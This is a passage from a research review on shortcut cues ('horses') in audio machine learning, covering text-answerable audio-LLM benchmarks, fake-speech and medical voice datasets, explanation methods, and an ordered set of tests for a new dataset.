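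He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, had found a similar effect by replacing each recording with 30 seconds of silence. Five models averaged 49.8% on the smaller version of MMAU, where guessing would give 25.5%. Foo and colleagues left out the audio altogether because silence can itself affect a model's answers.

The text-prior rate overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that only guessed would score 25% on MMAU, which is 36% of the average score with recordings. With chance subtracted from both scores, the models kept (44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25), or 45%, of their MMAU score. The same calculation gives 42% for MMAU-Pro and 29% for MMAR.

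The figure for MMAR should be lower still. According to López and colleagues, 17.1% of its questions have only two options, so chance is about

0.171 × 50% + 0.829 × 25% = 29.3%,

which is also the figure that He and colleagues use. With this correction, the models kept only about 18% of their above-chance score on MMAR.

Two of the models that Foo and colleagues tested on MMAU show why the score without audio is a better baseline than chance:

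| | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| No recording | 60.9% | 28.1% |
| With recording | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Gain over chance | 50.0 points | 40.2 points |
| Gain over no recording | 14.1 points | 37.1 points |

Audio Flamingo 3 answered 61% of the questions correctly without the recordings, and adding them raised its accuracy by 14 points. They raised DeSTA-2.5's by 37. Audio Flamingo 3 seems to get more from the recordings than DeSTA-2.5 when both are compared with chance, but chance is the score of a program that cannot read the question, so a gain over chance combines the benefit of the text with that of the sound. The gain over the text-only score isolates the benefit of the sound. It is still an incomplete measure of listening ability, because Audio Flamingo 3 could have gained at most 39 points, however well it processed the recordings.

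Text-only scores also depend on how researchers get the model to answer. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only models on questions about Spanish speech. A small Qwen3 model got 41.0% right, compared with 23.05% for guessing. A much larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 23.8%, but it refused to answer 53% of the questions without the audio and got about half of the rest right.

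The same text model can also score quite differently in different studies. On the smaller version of MMAU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.4% in the study by Foo and colleagues and 37.5% in the 2025 study by López and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.5% and 34.8%, respectively. A text-only score near chance is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's text contains no clues, especially if researchers tried only one model and one prompt.

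### How much of the recording a model needs

Foo and colleagues' second measure is audio reliance, or how much a model's performance depends on the sound. They cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and gave the model one piece at a time. On average, 22% to 30% of the questions needed audio, meaning the model was right with the full recording and wrong without it. Only 3.0% to 4.2% of these needed the whole recording, because the model got them wrong with each piece alone.

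This probably underestimates how many questions need the whole recording, because a question is ruled out if the model answers it correctly from any one piece. A model that guessed at random among four options, separately for each of five pieces, would be right at least once 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). A real model's answers to pieces of the same recording are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but it could still be large.

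Average accuracy on the pieces avoids this problem. With half of each MMAU recording, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 64.6% on music, from 72.8% to 68.3% on other sounds, and from 67.2% to 57.5% on speech. A short piece can contain relevant evidence, since one bark is enough to identify a dog. These results suggest that the benchmarks are poor tests of following a long recording, but not that the models use irrelevant cues.

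### Whether models ignore audio they are given

A benchmark is flawed if a model can answer its questions without the recordings. The model is a horse only if it also ignores the recordings when it has them. The eight models scored an average of 24 points higher on MMAU with the recordings than without them, so as a group they were not ignoring the audio.

A model that can answer many questions without the audio can still rely on the audio when it is available. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest text-prior rate on MMAU, at 81%, but depended heavily on the audio in another test. In *Does Location Matter?*, Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026) asked models whether a particular sound, such as laughter, was present in a recording. For the questions that a model correctly answered "yes", they then replaced the recording with blank audio and asked again. All of Audio Flamingo 3's answers changed to "no",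 but only 10.8% of Qwen2-Audio's did.

The contrast partly reflects each model's default answer. With no audio, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" a probability of about 93%, while Audio Flamingo 3 strongly favoured "no". Blank audio would push both models towards these defaults. When Khalooei and Sabokrou added the sound named in the question to recordings that lacked it, Qwen2-Audio changed 73% of its "no" answers to "yes", so it was using the audio. But its default was so strong that it answered "yes" to 87% of the original questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

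A more precise test removed only the few seconds that best matched the named sound. This changed 62.5% of Audio Flamingo 3's correct "yes" answers, compared with 41.5% when the researchers removed a random section of the same length. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 3.3% and 2.2%.

#### When the text contradicts the sound

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a spoken sentence and a transcript with one detail changed, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. The models still followed the transcript in many cases:

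| Model | Correct with audio alone | Followed the false transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Poor speech recognition cannot explain most of these errors, at least for the first two models. When Billa replaced the audio with an accurate automatic transcript, so that both sources were text, Gemini followed the false transcript only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. Gemini could use the speech but often gave the text more weight. Telling it that the false transcript had been deliberately corrupted reduced its errors from 19.0% to 3.8% on the English and Japanese sentences.

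Newer models can have the same weakness. *Listen, Do Not Copy* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-Omni copied a wrong answer from the accompanying text 94.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 47.0% for Ming-flash-omni-2.0.

Researchers can also keep the words the same and change only how someone says them. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, asked models which of two replies suited a speaker's tone. Some models could match two versions of a sentence to two replies but did much worse when they received only one version. Seven student listeners scored only 54% to 72% on the simpler task, where guessing would give 50%, so unclear examples may explain some of the models' errors.

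#### A newer Gemini model

In *AuDiR*, Wei, Ma and Chen (2026) tested Gemini-3.8-flash on 201 questions that require measurements from sound, such as working out a car's speed from the change in its pitch as it passes. Given the relevant rule of physics but no recording, the model got 23.9% right, about the 25% expected by chance. Adding the recording raised this to 31.3%, and also adding a text description of the relevant sounds, such as the two pitches, raised it to 98.5%.

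The model could apply the rules but apparently could not extract the necessary measurements from the audio. It is not a horse, because its score was so close to chance that it did not appear to perform the task. The 98.5% may be too high, because some descriptions in earlier versions of the benchmark revealed the answer, and Wei and colleagues had not finished checking the current ones.

### Repairs

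The simplest fix is to remove questions that models can answer without the audio. Wei and colleagues note that the MMAU and MMAR teams tested models with noise in place of the recordings but kept the questions that models still answered correctly. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory for spoken conversations, rejects questions that a model can answer from the wording or general knowledge. For questions about how something sounded, it also rejects those that a model can answer from a transcript.

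He et al. built a filter for training data. They gave 571,118 questions to three audio models with silence in place of the recordings, and classified a question as one where audio contributes little if at least two models answered it correctly. 54.8% of the questions met this criterion. Three models guessing independently among four options would give at least two correct answers about 16% of the time, so the flagged questions include some that need audio.

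Another fix is to rewrite the wrong options. Zang and colleagues had a language model propose many alternatives, then used a small text-only model to choose the most tempting ones. The average share of probability that this small model gave to the wrong options rose from 0.43 to 0.86, and the accuracy of the 11 text-only models they tested fell to near chance. Audio models also fell to chance or below when they received noise instead of music.

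A model with no preference among four options would put 0.75 of the probability on the wrong ones. The small text model puts 0.86 there, so the new options steer it towards wrong answers as well as removing clues from the text. An audio model with similar preferences has to overcome those preferences to answer correctly, so a low score may partly reflect the misleading options.

Adding answer options to a multiple-choice question reduces the benefit of guessing. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, normally offers ten options per question. Cutting them to four raised the strongest model's accuracy by 9.9 points and weaker models' accuracy by up to 18.5 points. Random guessing would get 25% of questions right instead of 10%, which could account for up to 15 points of the increase.

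The text of new benchmark questions can still contain clues to the answers. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of medical audio, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 60.5% with the recordings and 38.1% without them. *Music I Care About* (2026), which generates questions automatically, also reports scores above chance without the music. It suggests using Zang and colleagues' method to choose the incorrect answer options.

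#### Training on questions that need audio

He and colleagues also used their filter to improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on a mixture of questions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on only the questions that seemed to need audio. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting model. Training had raised its accuracy on MMAU by 5.0 points with the recordings and 6.4 points with silence, and on MMAR by 8.3 and 7.0 points. The first stage of training included questions that models could answer from text, which may explain some of the gain with silence.

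Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MMAU by 14.8 points when it was tested with the recordings and by 11.2 points when it was tested with silence. Even when they replaced all the training audio with silence, accuracy on real recordings rose by 7.6 points. When they removed the answer options from the test, the model trained on real audio gained only 2.3 points.

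They conclude that the training mostly taught models to exploit cues in the text. Learning to choose one of the listed options is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Qwen2-Audio gave an answer outside those options on 17.2% of the questions before training and 7.6% afterwards. Choosing a listed option more often would raise the score with or without audio, but wouldn't help on questions that have no options.

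Their breakdown also suggests a larger role for the recordings. They examined 122 MMAU questions that the trained model newly got right and the untrained model still got wrong in follow-up tests. Given silence instead of the recording, the trained model still got 53 right and missed the other 69. More than half of these corrections therefore depended on the recording, although the model could usually make them only when it had answer options.

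## What the cases share, and what each test can show

In each of the nine cases, the score changed a lot when researchers removed a cue or broke its link with the labels. The table gives one result per case.

| Case | Cue | How it got into the data | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre on GTZAN | Artist, and sound below 20 Hz | Few artists per genre; source of the low sound unknown | Artist filter, then removal of low sound as well | 79% | 55%, then 22% |
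| Singing detection | Frequency balance | Unknown | Random filters, chosen by their effect on the answers | F1 70–86% | Chance, or 89–100% |
| Ballroom dances | Something close to tempo | Music chosen for competitions with tempo limits | Tempo changes of up to 6% | 190 of 206 right | Chance, or 100% |
| Fake speech, ASVspoof 2019 | Silence around the speech | Speech generators leave it out | Trimming the silence | EER 3.6% | EER 15.5% |
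| Fake speech, pretrained network | The same silence | The same training recordings | Trimming only the test recordings | EER 1.5% | EER 7.8% |
| COVID-19 from voices | Mainly symptoms | Recruitment through a testing service | Matching | AUC 0.85 | AUC 0.62 |
| Alzheimer's, Pitt corpus | Probably background noise | Unknown differences in recording | Training on silence, then cleaning the audio | 97.2% | 82.0% |
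| AI-generated music | Peaks in the spectrum | The generator's decoder | Changing the playing speed | F1 0.998 | F1 0.008 |
| Audio language models, MMAU | Wording of the questions | The question writers | Leaving out the recording | 68.6% | 44.6% |

The sizes of these changes in score are not comparable. The measures differ, and for singing and ballroom dances, researchers searched for the modifications that would change the score most. The artist filter, ASVspoof 2019, COVID-19 and Pitt results also involved training new models, so altered training data may explain part of those drops.

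### Where the cues came from

Most of the cues have one of five origins, and the origin largely determines what can remove them.

In the clinical corpora, the classes were probably recorded under different conditions. The low sample rates in the COVID-19 competition had a similar effect. Putting different patients in the training and test data does not help with either problem.

Other cues come from choosing different people, or different music, for each class. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) attribute the strong link between symptoms and infection in the UK data partly to recruitment. The music on the ballroom website was chosen to suit competitions. Matching or better recruitment can fix this kind of problem, but noise reduction cannot.

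The silence cue in fake speech and the keypad tones in replayed speech both came from processing applied to only one class. Such a cue can vary in strength within a single dataset. Müller and colleagues found that the length of the initial silence gave an EER of 31% on the ASVspoof 2019 development set but 15% on the evaluation set, where more algorithms left out the silence. Checking only the development set would have underestimated the problem. The decoder peaks in generated music also come from processing one class, but that processing is what the detector is supposed to find.

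Repeated sources, such as GTZAN's artists or several recordings of one patient, are the easiest to fix because a new split is often enough. Cues in the wording of questions, which don't involve sound, affected both audio language models and the depression interviews, in which the interviewer's prompts revealed the diagnosis.

### What a result can prove

According to Sturm and Flexer, a high score on held-out data shows only that a system has learned something about the dataset. Further tests can narrow down what that is, but each leaves some explanations open.

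| Test | If it points to a cue | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one trivial feature | The feature predicts the labels, but a given model may not use it | The feature is weak alone, but may help in combination |
| Remove the relevant content | Something else in the data predicts the labels | The removed part may still contain a cue, such as a room's echo on a voice |
| Change irrelevant content | This model's answers depend on what changed, because of a confound or narrow training | The model may depend on something that did not change |
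| Split the data anew | Repeated sources raised the score, or the new training data are less varied | A cue shared by a whole class would survive the new split |
| Match the classes | The matched properties, or others linked to them, raised the score | The score may come from the task or from an unmeasured confound |
| Use data from elsewhere | The model does not transfer, for one of many possible reasons | The new data may have the same confound |

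A trivial feature can predict labels without making musical or medical sense. Sturm reduced each stretch of ballroom music to three numbers: the mean and variance of the network's 800 input values, and how often those values crossed 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier got over 70% of the labels right from these numbers. It isn't clear what they measure about the music, but this result makes 70% accuracy on this dataset weak evidence of rhythm recognition.

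Changing irrelevant content is the most direct test of a particular model, but the change may do more than intended. For example, cutting out silence also breaks the connection between silence and speech, and Zhang and colleagues blame this break for the failure of some detectors on two of the attacks.

Researchers can also misread the size of the effect if they look only at ratios. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, adding noise before fake speech multiplied one detector's cost by about 67 on the 2019 data but by only 1.67 on the 2021 data. The absolute increases were much closer, at about 0.26 and 0.20, so the detector was not much less sensitive to the noise on the 2021 data.

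After matching, it is hard to tell whether the remaining score is genuine. Coppock and colleagues tried to find out by describing each recording with only 14 numbers, which captured the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings varied. They assumed that a classifier limited to these numbers could succeed only through confounds. When they removed the test cases this classifier got right, the main network's balanced accuracy fell to 51%. The drop suggests that the network also relied on confounds, but removing one classifier's successes will usually lower the score of any similar classifier, whatever cue they share.

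Success on new data can be just as ambiguous. Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple models on the ballroom dataset and tested them on 3,484 recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same website about a decade later. The best model's accuracy fell only from 72% to 68%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 13%. Yet all seven had done much worse when Sturm and Flexer changed the tempo of the original test recordings. The models transferred well, probably because tempo and dance were still linked in the new recordings.

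### A cue that is available but unused

The first two tests in the table show which cues a dataset makes available, but not whether a particular model uses them. For example, detectors hardly used the keypad tones in ASVspoof 2017, and the ballroom network could not use the instruments that reveal many of the labels.

In the Pitt corpus, a less obvious example, a network given only silence was right 98.9% of the time, but Liu and colleagues list three earlier studies that used the original, noisy recordings and reported accuracies of 81.9%, 83.6% and 94.2%. The systems at the lower end must have failed to use much of the cue. The type of classifier matters too. When they replaced the network with standard classifiers and 6,373 hand-designed measurements of the silence, Liu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 87.6% at best.

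Jouaiti and Ma tried to connect the two questions by training classifiers on only the first second of each recording and testing them on full recordings. The weighted F1 was 0.73 for dysarthria in TORGO, where the first second usually contains no speech. A rule learned almost without speech therefore worked to some extent when speech was present. But a classifier trained on full recordings has more cues available and may learn a different rule.

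Testing in the other direction is more informative. A model trained normally can be tested on audio that should not contain the answer. Liu and colleagues, for example, took a network trained on patients' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. If the model still gets the labels right, it has learned something that the two kinds of audio share. A failure is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar audio may have caused it.

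### Explanation methods

All these tests require a guess about which cue a model may be using. Explanation methods can help to find one by estimating which parts of a recording, or which measurements of it, most affected the model's answer.

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, tested how well such methods find the right moments. Their method treats the classifier as a black box:

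1. Divide a recording into pieces of 100 milliseconds. Make about 3,000 copies, each with 20% to 40% of the pieces replaced by silence or noise.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Train a simpler model to predict the classifier's score from which pieces are missing. The pieces that matter most to this prediction count as the most important.

To create a horse, the researchers added a cough at a random point in each emotional speech recording labelled "happy". The classifier's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They then tested how well the importance of each piece of a recording identified the cough's position. The average AUC was 0.92, so someone who listened to the most important pieces would soon notice the coughs.

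This was a favourable case, because a cough is short, easy to recognise and unrelated to the words. A steady hum would be present in every piece, so no single moment would stand out, and tempo has no particular location. In Bolaños and colleagues' example, even a classifier trained on the original recordings gave some importance to an added cough, so a moment's importance does not prove that the model learned a shortcut in training.

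Choosing an explanation method is also hard when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers often use a "faithfulness" score, which measures how much a model's output changes when the supposedly important parts are missing. On recordings of drum hits, Bolaños and colleagues found that the method with the best faithfulness score was the worst at locating the relevant hits. Sturm and Flexer also cite studies in which popular explanation methods performed poorly on planted confounds.

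A plausible explanation can also be falsely reassuring. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness in TORGO, the explanation for full recordings looked medically plausible, but the labels could still be predicted from the non-speech segments.

Automating the search is harder still. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested an automated search on image classifiers. Their program grouped images with similar explanations, to separate those in which the model used a confound from those in which it did not. It performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between confound and label. Researchers most need those rare images, and audio datasets often have very few equivalents.

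### When a cue counts as irrelevant

A cue's relevance depends on the stated task, but people who agree on the task can still disagree about the cue. Coppock and colleagues set three requirements for a sound to be a useful sign of COVID-19. The infection must cause it, people must be unable to identify it themselves, and it must be common among infected people and rare among others. With some adaptation, these requirements help distinguish the disputed cues from one another.

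Symptoms meet the first requirement but fail the second, so they are better described as redundant than irrelevant. The peaks in generated music meet both, since the generator causes them and listeners cannot hear them. They may fail the third, because a new decoder may not leave the same peaks.

Silence length and dance tempo show that a cue's causal link to a label is different from its reliability. Text-to-speech systems often cause the missing silence in fake speech, but the link was reversed in the In-the-Wild recordings. A rhythm does not cause its tempo, yet tempo may be a more dependable cue to rhythm in competition music than silence is to fake speech.

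It therefore helps to ask separately whether the task explains the cue, whether the link will hold where people use the system, and whether there is an easier way to get the same information. The link with silence length is unlikely to hold in use, and there are easier ways to measure what it reveals. Tempo is a problem mainly because the system's designer wanted to model rhythm.

### Horses that are good enough

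Sturm writes in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that a horse may be "completely sufficient" for a particular application. For example, a tempo-based system could choose music for a dance class. Sturm adds that discovering a horse can help researchers improve both the system and its evaluation.

For a medical test, researchers can calculate whether a horse would be useful. Coppock and colleagues measure the benefit of a COVID-19 test in infections prevented. Let π be the share of people who are infected, R the number of others each would infect, and ε the harm of isolating one person, expressed in infections. If missed cases cause no extra infections, the average benefit per test is

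π × (R − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π) × ε × (1 − specificity).

Consider a horse that detects only whether someone has symptoms. In one of the populations that Coppock and colleagues simulated, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, so its sensitivity is 65% and its specificity 80%. Suppose that 2% of people are infected and R is 1. If ε is 0.02, the benefit is

0.02 × 0.98 × 0.65 − 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 0.009,

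or about nine infections prevented per 1,000 tests. If isolation does ten times as much harm, with ε at 0.2, the result is about −0.029, and the test does more harm than good.

The horse works the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from its cue alone whether it is useful. The calculation depends on accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, which have to come from the population that will take the test. Estimates from a biased study would be misleading.

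### An order for testing a new dataset

Suppose a team wants to detect tiredness from a spoken sentence. It has 1,000 recordings, four from each of 250 people. Half are of 125 nurses, recorded at a hospital after night shifts and labeled "tired". The other half are of 125 students, recorded at a university in the afternoon and labeled "rested". A network trained on a random 70% of the recordings classifies 92% of the rest correctly, where guessing would give 50%. All these numbers are invented.

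The team can start with the cheapest tests:

1. *Measure the files.* The team compares the classes on duration, loudness, sample rate and amount of silence, and listens to twenty recordings from each. A classifier given only the duration scores 64%, and one given only the loudness scores 58%. Neither comes close to 92%, but both may contribute. This takes an afternoon.

2. *Split by person.* With the random split, about 97% of the test recordings (1 − 0.3³) come from someone who also appears in the training data. The team puts all of each person's recordings on one side and retrains the network. Accuracy falls to 84%. This costs one round of training, but it has to come early because recognising voices would otherwise inflate every later result.

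3. *Train on the parts without speech.* A classifier given only these parts scores 79%, so the background probably differs between the hospital and the university. The team does not yet know whether its network uses that difference.

4. *Swap the backgrounds.* The team adds hospital noise to the students' test recordings and university noise to the nurses'. Without retraining, the network's accuracy falls from 84% to 61%. As a control, the team adds each group's own noise at the same volume, and the network scores 82%. The extra noise alone therefore does little harm, and the network must be using the type of background. If swapping had made no difference, an explanation method might have suggested another cue to test.

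5. *Retrain with both backgrounds in every recording.* The new network scores 72% whichever background the team adds to the test recordings. It has lost some of its score but no longer seems to depend on the room.

6. *Match the people.* The nurses are mostly older than the students, and only 30 from each group can be matched by age and sex. When the team tests on these 60 people, using networks trained on others, accuracy is 66%. Four recordings of one voice are not independent, so the margin of error could be as large as 12 points either way. The team cannot tell whether age contributed to the 72%.

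7. *Record new people.* The most expensive test is also the most informative. The team records 100 other nurses in one room with one microphone, once after a night shift and once after a night's sleep. Age, job and voice are now the same in both classes, and the network scores 63%. Even with a cautious margin of about 10 points, this is better than chance. The team should make both recordings at the same time of day, or the network could be responding to the hour. It should also ask the nurses how long they have slept, since that one answer may predict tiredness better than the network does.
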